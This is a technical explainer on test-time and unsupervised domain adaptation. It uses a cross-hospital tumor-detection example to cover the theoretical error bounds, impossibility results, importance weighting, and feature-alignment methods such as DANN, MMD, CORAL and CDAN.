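# Test-time adaptation and unsupervised domain adaptation

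## What does it mean for a model to adapt without labels?

Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that deals with models trained on one kind of data and used on another. The source domain is the distribution that supplied the training data, which includes both inputs and their correct answers, called labels. The target domain is the different distribution that supplies the inputs in use, which have no labels. Unsupervised domain adaptation trains a model on labeled source data and unlabeled target data together, before deployment. Test-time adaptation updates an already trained model on the unlabeled inputs it receives while making predictions. The baseline for both is the source-only model, which is trained on source data and used without any adaptation.

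A standard example is tumor detection across hospitals. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) includes a task built from lymph node slides from five hospitals, in which a model decides whether an image patch of 96 by 96 pixels contains tumor. The training set has 302,436 labeled patches from 30 slides at three hospitals, and the test set has 85,054 patches from ten slides at a hospital not used in training (*Accuracy on the Line*, 2021). A standard network classified 93.2% of held-out patches from the training hospitals correctly, but only 70.3% of those from the new one. Half the patches contain tumor, so random guessing would get 50%, and the network lost more than half of its advantage over guessing at the new hospital. Some of that loss may have occurred because the new hospital's slides are harder to classify for other reasons. Laboratories stain tissue before they photograph it,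 and staining is probably the main source of variation between hospitals in data of this kind, though scanners and patients differ too.

The new hospital can contribute slides, in quantity. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, added 600,030 unlabeled patches from it, on the reasoning that hospitals accumulate slides in the course of ordinary work while labels cost a pathologist's time. So a developer has the source inputs, the source labels and the target inputs. Without the target labels, nobody can measure accuracy at the new hospital, never mind train for it directly. Every method in this field therefore optimizes a stand-in, some quantity computable from the data at hand and the model's own outputs, and relies on the stand-in moving together with the true error. (Theory can bound the true error, but only under assumptions about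 how the two domains relate.)

That reliance can fail. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, a network trained without target data, using only source patches with random changes of color and other alterations, reached 82.0% accuracy at the new hospital. Pre-training the network on unlabeled target patches, so that altered copies of the same patch got similar internal representations, raised accuracy to 91.4%. Training it on its own predicted labels for those patches lowered accuracy to 67.7%. The 82.0% and 67.7% figures have standard deviations of seven or eight points across training runs, but the methods still differ enough to show that using unlabeled data can lower accuracy as well as raise it.

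Larger models have narrowed the gap between hospitals without closing it. Developers now often start from a pathology foundation model, a large network pre-trained on many slides, and build specific classifiers on top. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that the features inside such models grouped images by medical center more strongly than by tissue or cancer type. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues scored twenty of these models and found none fully robust to a change of center. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) tested twelve and found them more robust than older networks, but still less accurate when the test data differed from the training data. In November 2026, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*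 (2026) reported that extra training against stain and scanner differences raised a cross-center robustness index for every model tried, by between 0.048 and 0.366.

Even a few labels can greatly improve adaptation. *MedAdaptAgent* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten transfers of models that outline structures in medical images to new sites. Without adaptation, the mean Dice score, which measures overlap with the expert's outline and equals 1 when the two coincide, was 0.483. Each of the fixed test-time methods run without labels made most of the ten transfers worse. A system that accepted an update only when it passed label-free checks changed two of the ten models and reached a mean of 0.502. With twenty labeled images per site, the mean rose to 0.774. Adapting without labels is the remaining option when even twenty labeled images are unavailable, or when the data change faster than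 anyone can label them.

### Which data a method may use, and when

| Setting | Data available for adaptation | When the model changes | Do the changes persist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Labeled source data and unlabeled target data | During training, before deployment | Yes; the model then stays fixed |
| Source-free adaptation | The trained source model and a whole set of unlabeled target data | After source training, before the final predictions | Yes; the model then stays fixed |
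| Test-time adaptation on one batch | The trained source model and the current batch, which may be a single input | At the moment of prediction | No; the next batch starts from the source model |
| Continual test-time adaptation | The trained source model and the current batch of a changing stream | At every batch, alongside prediction | Yes; each update builds on the last |

In the hospital example, unsupervised domain adaptation requires the slides from the old and new hospitals to be in one place, which patient privacy may rule out. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) lists bandwidth and profit as other reasons a developer might release a model without its training data. Source-free adaptation, as *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (2020) formulates it, uses only the source model and the unlabeled target inputs. All the target inputs are available from the start,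 so a method can pass over them many times before making its final predictions.

Test-time adaptation can work with as little as one unlabeled image. *MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) makes altered copies of the image and takes one training step to make the model's predictions across the copies more confident and consistent. It then predicts the image's label and resets the model before the next image. Researchers call adaptation "episodic" when they reset the model after each batch and "online" when the changes carry over.

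Online adaptation becomes harder when the surroundings will not hold still. Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, had in mind a car that drives from sunshine into rain, or comes out of a tunnel into glare that overexposes its camera. Write θₜ for the model's parameters at step t, xₜ for the current batch, α for the step size and L for some loss that needs no labels. The update is then

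θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α ∇L(xₜ; θₜ)

At t = 0 the parameters are those of the source model, and in the basic form of the setting they are never reset. If the model learns an error from one batch, it starts adapting to the next batch with that error already in its parameters.

Researchers disagree about what "test-time adaptation" covers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) counts source-free adaptation as one kind, whereas *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) reserves the term for adaptation that happens along with prediction. The narrower usage is more helpful because a developer can inspect a source-free model before releasing it, but not a model that keeps changing between predictions. Test-time training is closely related and also updates the model in use, but it requires the network to learn a side task during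 source training, such as recognizing how far an image has been rotated. The network then continues training on that task with the test inputs.

### Covariate shift and label shift

Let x be an input, y its label, and p(x, y) their joint probability. Adaptation is necessary when p(x, y) differs between source and target, which can happen in several ways.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while p(y | x), the probability of each label given an input, stays the same. A new stain, for example, changes how the patches look but not their correct labels. The problem is that the network had little training data like the new patches. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra et al., 2026) gives the example of a driving model trained in clear weather that then encounters fog.

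Under label shift, the class frequencies p(y) change while p(x | y), the distribution of inputs within each class, stays the same. The correct prediction for the same input can therefore change. Suppose that half the people in the training data have a disease, and that a certain finding on the scan occurs in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. Someone with the finding then has an 80% chance of being sick. If the model is then used in a screening program where 10% have the disease, 80 of the 100 sick and 180 of the 900 healthy in every 1,000 people will show the finding. Someone with the finding now has an 80 in 260 chance of being sick, or about 31%.

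The two assumptions can lead to opposite corrections. If the new hospital's patches are darker on average, the cause may be a stronger dye or a larger share of tumors, and removing the darkness would be right in the first case but wrong in the second. Unlabeled inputs alone may not be enough to tell which it is. The tumor task of Koh and colleagues avoids this problem by keeping equal numbers of tumor and normal patches at every stage. Xiao and Snoek note that the large majority of test-time methods assume covariate shift. They also describe concept shift, where the input distribution stays the same but p(y | x) changes, for instance because annotators follow different rules. A method that uses only target inputs could not detect or correct this change.

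### What a method can compute without labels

A classifier normally ends by giving each class a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. For a patch these might be 0.9 for tumor and 0.1 for normal. Prediction entropy measures how spread out they are:

H(p) = −Σ p(c) log p(c), with the sum running over the classes c

With natural logarithms, a split of 0.5 and 0.5 has entropy 0.693, the maximum for two classes. A split of 0.9 and 0.1 has entropy 0.325, and complete certainty has entropy 0. The formula contains no label, which makes it convenient here but also dangerous, because a prediction of 0.9 for tumor has the same entropy whether or not the patch contains tumor. Tent, the best-known test-time method, lowers entropy on the incoming data. The formula also assumes that exactly one class is correct, which suits photographs better than chest X-rays, where several diseases may appear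 together. *Leveraging Pathology Co-occurrence for Test-Time Adaptation in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives less weight to images whose predicted combination of diseases departs from the usual pattern.

A pseudo-label is the model's own prediction used as if it were the true label. In the simplest version, the patch above becomes a training example labeled "tumor", and a training step pushes the 0.9 closer to 1. If the patch is actually normal, this step makes the error worse. Liang and colleagues point out that pseudo-labels under a shift inevitably include errors, and much of the work on pseudo-labels involves cleaning them, discarding the doubtful ones or choosing a loss that tolerates mistakes. Pseudo-labels are closely related to entropy. If the pseudo-label is the full set of probabilities instead of only the winning class, the usual training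 loss between prediction and pseudo-label is exactly the entropy.

The last piece is the normalization layer. Most modern networks contain many of these, and each one rescales the features that pass through it. In batch normalization, the type that matters most here, the layer takes each feature channel (the response of one learned detector, say for a certain color or texture) and computes

output = γ (x − μ) / σ + β

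The normalization statistics are the mean μ and standard deviation σ, which the layer estimates from the data during training and ordinarily keeps fixed afterwards. The affine parameters are the scale γ and offset β, which training adjusts along with the network's other weights. Suppose a channel that responds to purple has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 at the source hospitals, but a new hospital uses more dye and the mean there is 4. With the old statistics, a typical patch from the new hospital is normalized to 2 instead of 0, so every later layer receives it as unusually purple. Replacing μ with the new mean returns the patch to 0 and requires no labels. Changing γ and β instead requires a loss function and a gradient, but these parameters are few. They made up less than 1% of the parameters in the networks that Wang and colleagues adapted with Tent.

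### The usual test beds

Research in this area relies on a few public image collections. ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C are copies of two standard test sets, with 1,000 and ten classes respectively, altered by 15 types of artificial corruption, such as noise, at five levels of severity. Experiments on continual adaptation usually present the corruptions one after another, with 10,000 images of each for CIFAR-10-C and 5,000 for ImageNet-C. Office-Home is used to test adaptation from ordinary photographs of objects to stylized pictures of them. DomainNet serves the same purpose on a larger scale and includes sketches. VisDA pairs synthetic renderings of objects with photographs. WILDS, the source of the tumor task, contains ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, between hospitals, wildlife cameras, countries or groups of users. Its second version adds 14.5 million unlabeled examples to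 eight of them.

Success on the artificial shifts has not reliably predicted success on the natural ones. When Sagawa and colleagues checked their implementations on DomainNet's shift from photographs to sketches, all but one of the methods beat ordinary training. On WILDS, most of the same methods did not, even with careful tuning. The only clear successes were on two of the eight datasets, the tumor patches and a collection of satellite images.

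### From selection bias to updates in use

Statisticians studied this problem before deep learning as sample selection bias, which occurs, for example, when the people who answer a survey are not a fair sample of the population. In 2000 Hidetoshi Shimodaira analyzed a correction for covariate shift that weights each source example by how much more common its input is in the target domain. In 2006 Huang and colleagues obtained such weights from unlabeled data. Speech researchers had already adapted an acoustic model to a new speaker without labels in 1998, which Liang and colleagues identify as the first appearance of test-time adaptation. Xiao and Snoek trace the idea to Vladimir Vapnik's advice not to solve a more general problem than the one at hand, which here is predicting particular test inputs. In the 2010s researchers turned to feature alignment, which trains a network so that its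 internal features have the same distribution on source and target data. Around 2020 they began adapting models without the source data, through source-free adaptation, test-time training and Tent. Wang and colleagues described continual test-time adaptation in 2022, and Maharana and colleagues report that work on it has grown rapidly since then. Other researchers have applied the idea to language models that learn as they answer.

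## When can unlabeled target data help at all?

Unlabeled target inputs can improve a classifier only if something is already known about how the two domains relate. Suppose the new hospital's patches have either the labels a pathologist would give them or the reverse of those labels. A method that learns from the unlabeled patches produces the same classifier in both cases, because the patches are the same. Every patch it gets right in one case, it gets wrong in the other, so its two error rates add up to 100% and at least one of them is 50% or more. Collecting more unlabeled patches doesn't help, because they would also be the same in both cases.

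Reversed labels are unlikely in pathology, but a milder form of the problem affects the decision whether to adapt at all. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, constructed two small worlds with identical input distributions. In the first, the expected loss is 0.56 if the source model is kept and 0.25 if it is adapted. In the second, the expected loss is 0.21 if the model is kept and 0.53 if it is adapted. If both worlds are equally likely, someone who chooses from unlabeled data alone will be wrong half the time, and their average loss will be at least 0.156 higher than if they always made the better choice.

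### A bound on the target error

What has to be known? The standard answer is a theorem by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns classifiers with two possible answers that belong to a fixed set H, for instance all linear classifiers on some list of features. For every classifier h in H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

where ε_T(h) is the error rate of h on the target domain.

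The source error ε_S(h) is easy to measure, since the developer has source labels.

The divergence d(S, T) captures how differently classifiers can behave on the two domains. Take two classifiers h and h′ from H and compare how often they disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap that any pair can produce:

d(S, T) = 2 sup |P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′)|

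It runs from 0 to 2, and it ignores any difference between the domains to which no pair of classifiers in H would respond.

The joint error λ is the smallest sum of source and target error, ε_S + ε_T, that any single classifier in H achieves. The classifier that achieves it is h\*.

Suppose a tumor classifier errs on 5% of source patches, half the divergence is 0.10, and h\* errs on 1% of patches in each domain, so that λ is 0.02. The target error is then at most 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.17. The proof takes the same route as the arithmetic. On the source, h and h\* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which is at most 6% of patches. By the definition of the divergence, they disagree on at most 10 percentage points more of the target, or 16%. Since h\* itself is wrong on only 1% of the target, h is wrong on at most 17%. This is a ceiling, and the actual error might be 6%. (Estimating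 the divergence from a finite sample adds a further term, which shrinks as the sample grows.)

Measuring the divergence requires no disease labels. Mark every source patch 0 and every target patch 1, in equal numbers, and train a classifier to tell them apart. If err is the lowest error rate that such a domain classifier can reach, then

d = 2 (1 − 2 err)

A domain classifier that can only guess has an error of 50%, which gives a divergence of 0, and a perfect one gives a divergence of 2. The example's divergence of 0.20 corresponds to a domain classifier that is wrong 45% of the time. Strictly, the domain classifier has to be the best one among all the patterns of disagreement between pairs of classifiers in H. All known algorithms for finding it take exponential time, even for linear classifiers, according to *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan,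 2023). In practice, developers use the domain classifier that training produces. This can underestimate the divergence, in which case the sum is no longer a guaranteed ceiling.

It can still be a useful guide. In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues trained a part-of-speech tagger on financial news and tested it on biomedical abstracts. They compared three ways of representing words for the tagger.

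| Description of the word | Loss on source data | Estimated divergence | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection to 200 dimensions | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.07 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

Structural correspondence learning describes features by how often they occur together with features common in both domains. It achieved a low divergence while keeping most of the information a tagger needs. The random projection had an almost equally low divergence but the worst target error, because it also discarded much of that information. The bound is a poor numerical guarantee here. The divergence with all features was 1.796, and half of that already puts the bound at about 0.9 or higher, but the tagger using those features was wrong only a quarter of the time.

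These bounds are even looser for neural networks. In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) reviewed 25 published bounds of this kind and found that none of the original papers had computed the whole bound. They computed four of them on digit and chest X-ray tasks designed to be favorable. All four exceeded 1, which makes them uninformative because an error rate can never exceed 1. Some fell below 1 when they used part of the training data to set up the analysis.

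### The term nobody can measure

The joint error λ includes the target error of h\*, so estimating it requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues remark that someone with enough of those would not need to adapt a source classifier. In their experiments on product reviews, they treated λ as negligible, reasoning that words of praise and complaint mean much the same for books as for kitchenware. That judgment is reasonable, but it rests on knowledge of language, not on the data. In the tumor example, raising λ from 0.02 to 0.40 raises the upper bound on target error from 0.17 to 0.55, which is worse than guessing, although the labeled source patches and the unlabeled target patches may be unchanged. Training the features to reduce the divergence does not avoid the problem, since it can increase λ.

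Klivans and colleagues let the algorithm return no classifier if the target inputs look too unlike the source inputs, but required it to return one when the two input distributions are equal. With this option, they obtained efficient algorithms for several standard types of classifier, including linear ones, when the source inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. One approach compares the averages, variances and higher moments of the source and target inputs and returns no classifier if they differ too much. But Klivans and colleagues also proved that the error such an algorithm can certify must grow in proportion to λ.

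### Why covariate shift is not enough

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that the reversed labels remain a problem even under covariate shift, where each input has the same label probabilities in both domains. Covariate shift is not enough for adaptation to succeed when combined with only a small divergence or only a small λ. A small divergence and a small λ are sufficient together, and assuming covariate shift as well adds nothing.

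Their construction for a small divergence uses numbers between 0 and 1 as inputs and threshold classifiers, which output 1 below some cutoff and 0 above it. The inputs are evenly spaced points, a tiny distance apart, that alternate between source and target. All source points have label 0. Any interval contains nearly the same share of each domain, so the divergence is close to zero. Covariate shift also holds, because no input occurs in both domains and so none can have a different label in each. But the target labels could be all 0 or all 1, and the learner's data would be the same either way. If they are all 1, every threshold's source and target errors add up to nearly 1, so λ is large. For any learner and any amount of data, one of the two labelings gives a target error of at least 50% with probability at least one half.

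For an example with small λ, suppose the source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.97 and 0.99 and label 1 everywhere else. The target inputs all lie above 0.99, again in the gaps between source points. If the target labels are all 1, a cutoff at 1 makes no target errors and is wrong on 2% of the source. If they are all 0, a cutoff at 0.97 makes no target errors and is wrong on 1% of the source. Each case therefore has a classifier that does well on both domains, but the learner cannot find out which case it is in. λ is small in both cases because the target lies entirely in a region with only 1% of the source inputs, so the predictions there have little effect on the source error.

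These examples look contrived, and Ben-David and colleagues wrote in their 2006 paper that they did not expect such cases in realistic problems with a rich enough set of classifiers. But the interleaved points resemble real images in one respect. A patch from the new hospital will practically never match an old patch pixel for pixel, so the rule that identical patches have identical labels puts practically no constraint on the new patches' labels. The rule becomes useful only with the further assumption that similar patches usually have the same label. Even then, the number of examples required can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) recounts from a 2012 result by Ben-David and Urner.

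Another of their results shows how many examples a learner can need when it has no target labels. Suppose all target inputs share one label, the divergence is zero, and every target input is at least half as common in the source as in the target. One labeled target example would reveal the shared label. Without one, a learner needs at least √((1 − 2(ε + δ)) N) source and target examples in total, where N is the number of possible inputs, ε is the error it may make, and δ is the probability that it fails. For a trillion possible inputs, with ε and δ both 0.1, that is about 775,000 examples.

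### Reweighting the source data

Importance weighting, the correction that Shimodaira analyzed in 2000, gives each source example the weight

w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x)

Suppose 90% of source patches have a pale stain and 10% a dark one, while the new hospital has half of each. The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for pale patches and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for dark ones. A classifier that errs on 2% of pale and 20% of dark patches has a source error of 3.8%. Its weighted source error is 0.9 × 0.56 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 5 × 0.20 = 0.11, which equals its error at the new hospital. On average, the weighted source error equals the target error if covariate shift holds and the supports overlap, meaning every input possible in the target is also possible in the source.

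Ben-David, Luu and colleagues used the thresholds above to show how badly it can go otherwise. Ordinary training on the source sets the cutoff at 0.97, with 1% source error, so the classifier predicts 0 for every target input. Reweighting counts only the source inputs above 0.99, which have label 1, and moves the cutoff to 1. With the same inputs, this cuts the target error from 100% to 0 if the target labels are 1, but raises it from 0 to 100% if they are 0.

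The formula is sound, since the harmful case violates one of its conditions. Either the same inputs have changed their labels, which violates the covariate shift assumption, or the target points lie in gaps between source points, which violates the overlap assumption. But a developer cannot rule out the harmful case because, as Breitholtz and Johansson note, covariate shift cannot be verified statistically.

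Large weights make the estimate noisy even when both conditions hold. With the stain weights above, 1,000 source patches give an estimate about as noisy as 360 unweighted ones would, by the usual formula for effective sample size. When a domain classifier can separate the hospitals almost perfectly, a few source patches may carry nearly all the weight. One remedy, which *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses, is to raise the weights to a power that pulls them toward 1. This makes the estimate less noisy but weakens the correction, and the best power depends on properties of the problem that the developer does not know.

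Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that importance weights influence a deep network early in training and then lose their effect if the network can classify all its training examples correctly. Wang and Chatterji (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, traced this to the usual cross-entropy loss, which shrinks exponentially as the network becomes more confident. Losses that shrink more slowly restored the effect of the importance weights.

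### Where the inputs do carry information

When the divergence and λ are both small, training on the source alone is enough, and the unlabeled target data serve only to estimate the divergence. In some other problems, they also help the learner choose a better classifier. The survey describes one with three points in a row, labeled 1, 0 and 1, which no single straight cut can classify correctly. The source contains all three equally often, but the target contains only the middle point and one of the outer ones. A learner restricted to straight cuts needs to know which outer point it can misclassify without causing errors on the target. It can learn this from a few unlabeled target inputs, but not from any amount of labeled source data.

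Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, give an example where adaptation is easy even though the divergence is as large as possible. The source inputs lie on a vertical line segment centered on the origin, and the target inputs lie on a parallel segment to the right, at an unknown height. The learner knows in advance that the true boundary passes through the midpoints of both segments. Unlabeled target inputs reveal the height and therefore the boundary, and a labeled source example shows which label belongs to each side. Dong and colleagues object that the classical bounds describe the worst classifier in H and ignore such links between inputs and labels. They propose measuring difficulty by how uncertain the target labels remain after the learner has seen all its data. This measure requires someone to specify first which combinations of domains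 and labels are likely.

A wrong guess about how the target differs from the source can make a classifier worse, as Jhawar and Wang show with a simple example. Two equally common classes have scores centered on −2 and +2 with standard deviation 1, and the classifier's threshold is 0. In the target, the mean score is 1. If all scores have shifted up by 1, moving the threshold to 1 lowers the error from 8.0% to 2.3%. If instead the positive class now makes up 75% of cases, the same change raises the error from 2.3% to 11.9%. The mean alone can't show which explanation is right, though the full distribution of scores could. Even when the scores have shifted, estimating the new mean from n inputs adds noise, so adapting helps only if the shift exceeds roughly 2.24/√n, or about 0.22 for a batch of 100.

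*On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model updated by gradient steps can recover after a shift if, among other conditions, the gradient of the label-free loss points in broadly the same direction as the gradient of the true loss. Checking that condition directly would require labels.

Most methods rely on one or more of four assumptions. The first is overlapping support, which means that every kind of input in the target also occurs in the source, so under covariate shift the source labels cover all the inputs the model will receive. The second is pure label shift, where only the class frequencies change, and a developer can work out the new frequencies from the model's predictions if the classes are distinguishable. The third is that the classes form well-separated clusters, so the unlabeled inputs show where the boundaries can run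 and the source model only has to assign a class to each cluster. The fourth is that the domain changes in small steps, so the model is still mostly right after each step and can be retrained on its own predictions before the next.

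## Does it help to make source and target features indistinguishable?

Feature alignment is meant to reduce the divergence term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. A developer can't change the inputs from the new hospital, but a network converts each input into internal features before classifying it. Training can change those features until the two domains look alike, but this can also raise the joint error λ.

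### Domain-adversarial training

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, built alignment into ordinary network training. Their method, DANN, joins three networks. A feature extractor turns each input into a list of numbers. A label classifier predicts the class from those numbers, and a domain classifier predicts from the same numbers whether the input came from the source or the target. Each training step goes as follows:

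1. Draw a batch with equal numbers of labeled source inputs and unlabeled target inputs, and compute their features.
2. Compute the label loss on the source inputs and the domain loss on all the inputs.
3. Change the label classifier to reduce the label loss, and the domain classifier to reduce the domain loss.
4. Change the feature extractor to reduce the label loss and increase the domain loss.

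With κ as the weight of the domain term, the joint objective is

E = L_label − κ L_domain

The feature extractor and the label classifier minimize E, while the domain classifier maximizes it. For the feature extractor's parameters θ_F and a step size α, the update is

θ_F ← θ_F − α (∂L_label/∂θ_F − κ ∂L_domain/∂θ_F)

Ordinary training would add the gradients from the label classifier and the domain classifier, which would make the domains easier to tell apart. Ganin and colleagues therefore placed a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. It passes the features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −1 during backpropagation.

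Suppose there is a single feature f, and the domain classifier gives an input the probability 1/(1 + e^(−f)) of coming from the target. A target patch with f = 2 gets a probability of 0.88. The gradient of its domain loss is −0.12, so ordinary training would raise f. With a step of size 1 applied directly to f, the reversed gradient instead lowers it to about 1.88, and raises f for a source patch from −2 to about −1.88. Further steps bring the domains closer until the domain classifier does no better than chance. The label loss is still needed, because a feature extractor that gave every patch the same number would align the domains perfectly but be useless for predicting labels. Ganin and colleagues started κ at 0 and raised it toward 1, since an untrained domain classifier gives noisy gradients.

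DANN worked very well on some tasks but not all. A network trained on handwritten digits classified 52.3% correctly when the same kind of digits appeared over color photographs. DANN raised this to 76.7%, while training on target labels gave 96.0%. Adapting from computer-generated numbers to photographs of house numbers raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1%, close to the 92.2% reached with target labels. But DANN did not improve on the unadapted network's accuracy of about 25% when adapting from handwritten digits to house numbers.

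In twelve transfers between types of product reviews, DANN was on average only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than the same network without adaptation. Features from a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct inputs from corrupted copies, raised the unadapted network's accuracy on all twelve. Yet those features made the domains easier to tell apart than raw word counts did, so better transfer evidently doesn't require a smaller divergence between domains.

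### Other quantities to match

DANN penalizes any difference between source and target features that its domain classifier can detect, while other methods choose in advance which quantity to compare. If that quantity is the average, the method can miss a difference in spread. For example, if the source features are split evenly between −1 and 1, and the target features between −2 and 2, both averages are 0, so comparing them would not reveal the difference.

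Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, first maps each feature vector into a much larger space and compares the averages there. A kernel k, which measures how similar two vectors are, gives the answer without computing the map:

MMD² = average k(s, s′) + average k(t, t′) − 2 × average k(s, t)

Here s and s′ are source features, and t and t′ are target features. With the Gaussian kernel k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2), the example gives 0.568 + 0.500 − 0.618 = 0.450. Training reduces this number along with the label loss and needs no domain classifier. The result depends on the kernel's width, which the developer must choose.

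Correlation alignment, or CORAL, compares the source and target covariances, which measure how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. In the example, the source variance is 1 and the target variance is 4, so the loss is the squared difference, 9, up to a scaling factor. CORAL takes little compute, but on its own it doesn't measure differences in the averages or in anything finer than the covariances.

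Optimal transport looks for the plan that moves the source features onto the target features with the smallest average distance. A plan specifies how much of each source point goes to each target point. If the source points are −1 and 1 and the target points are −2 and 2, moving −1 to −2 and 1 to 2 gives an average distance of 1, whereas the crossed plan gives 3. A method can use the smallest average distance as a loss, or move the labeled source points according to the best plan and train a classifier on the moved points.

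All these methods can match the domains as a whole while putting tumor patches from one hospital on top of normal patches from the other. *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2017) addressed this with CDAN, a method that gives the domain classifier each feature multiplied by each predicted class probability. For a patch with features (2, 1) and probabilities of 0.9 for tumor and 0.1 for normal, the domain classifier receives (1.8, 0.9) in the tumor slots and (0.2, 0.1) in the normal slots. It can then compare the domains class by class. CDAN relies on pseudo-labels for the target, so a variant gives confident predictions more weight: 2 for a certain prediction and 1.5 for an even split between two classes.

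In the tests by Long and colleagues, conditioning on the predicted class made more difference than the choice between MMD and DANN. They tested ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on Office-Home, which has 65 classes, and averaged accuracy over twelve transfers. The source-only model reached 46.1%, an MMD method 56.3%, DANN 57.6%, CDAN 63.8%, and CDAN with the confidence weights 65.8%.

### A perfect match with the wrong labels

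Matching features is useful only if inputs with the same features have the same labels in both domains. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) used an example with single numbers as inputs to show how badly feature matching can fail.

The source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 0 up to −0.5 and label 1 above it. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5 and label 0 from 1.5 up. A classifier that outputs 1 between −0.5 and 1.5, and 0 elsewhere, makes no errors in either domain. If H contains this classifier, λ is 0.

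Now let the feature extractor compute

g(x) = x + 1 if x ≤ 0, and x − 1 if x > 0

Both domains become evenly spread between 0 and 1, so every measure of the distance between them is 0. But the source input −0.8, with label 0, and the target input 1.2, with label 1, both land on 0.2. The same thing happens everywhere: in the new features the source labels are 0 below 0.5 and 1 above, and the target labels are the reverse. Whatever a classifier outputs at a given point, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other. Therefore

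ε_S + ε_T = 1

for every classifier that uses these features. One with no source errors gets every target input wrong. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues still holds, but only because λ has risen from 0 to 1.

A small change to the feature extractor would have avoided the failure. If it computed 2 − x for the target inputs instead of x − 1, the target would again be evenly spread between 0 and 1, but 1.2 would land on 0.8, where the source label is also 1. Every target input would then get the right label. Both feature extractors have zero divergence and allow zero source error, so they score the same on the training objective, and the developer can't tell from the available data which one is right.

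### When the class frequencies differ

The counterexample depends on an unlucky map, but when class frequencies differ between domains, perfect alignment forces errors in at least one domain under every map. Suppose half the source patches are normal and half contain tumor, while 90% of the target patches are normal. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, the classifier must label the same fraction of patches as tumor in both. If it makes no source errors, that fraction is 50%. Only 10% of the target patches contain tumor, so at least 40% of the target patches are normal patches that it labels as tumor.

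Allowing some source errors can reduce target errors, but the two error rates always add up to at least 40%. For example, a classifier that outputs "normal" 70% of the time is wrong on at least 20% of each domain. Optimal transport has the same limit, because any plan that moves all the source patches onto all the target patches must send 40% of them from tumor to normal.

Zhao and colleagues proved a bound that also covers imperfect alignment:

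ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_JS(Y) − d_JS(Z))²

Here d_JS(Y) is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the class frequencies of the two domains, and d_JS(Z) is the same distance between their feature distributions. The distance runs from 0 to 1, and the bound applies when d_JS(Y) is at least as large as d_JS(Z). For the tumor example with perfect alignment, d_JS(Y) is 0.38 and d_JS(Z) is 0, so the errors must add up to at least 7%. Counting predictions gives a much stronger bound of 40%. In the counterexample above, where both domains have equal numbers of each class, the bound is 0 although the errors add up to 1.

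To test whether this happens in real networks, Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on four transfers between three digit datasets with different class frequencies. Target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then declined slowly, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. This fits the theory, but ordinary overfitting could produce the same pattern. Ganin and colleagues had seen a slight decline of this kind on photographs of office objects, and it became much more pronounced when they switched off the domain classifier.

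*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) tested this more cleanly by using the same collection of handwritten digits as source and target, then removing one digit class after another from the target. Training on the source alone should do well, since the source still contains every kind of target image. DANN did steadily worse as more classes were removed. When the target was digits over color photographs, DANN helped if the class frequencies differed a little, but as they diverged further it eventually did no better than the source-only model.

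### Information lost on the way to the features

Johansson and colleagues also objected to the theory behind alignment. Ben-David and colleagues' bound holds for fixed features, but training changes the features and may discard information needed only for the target domain.

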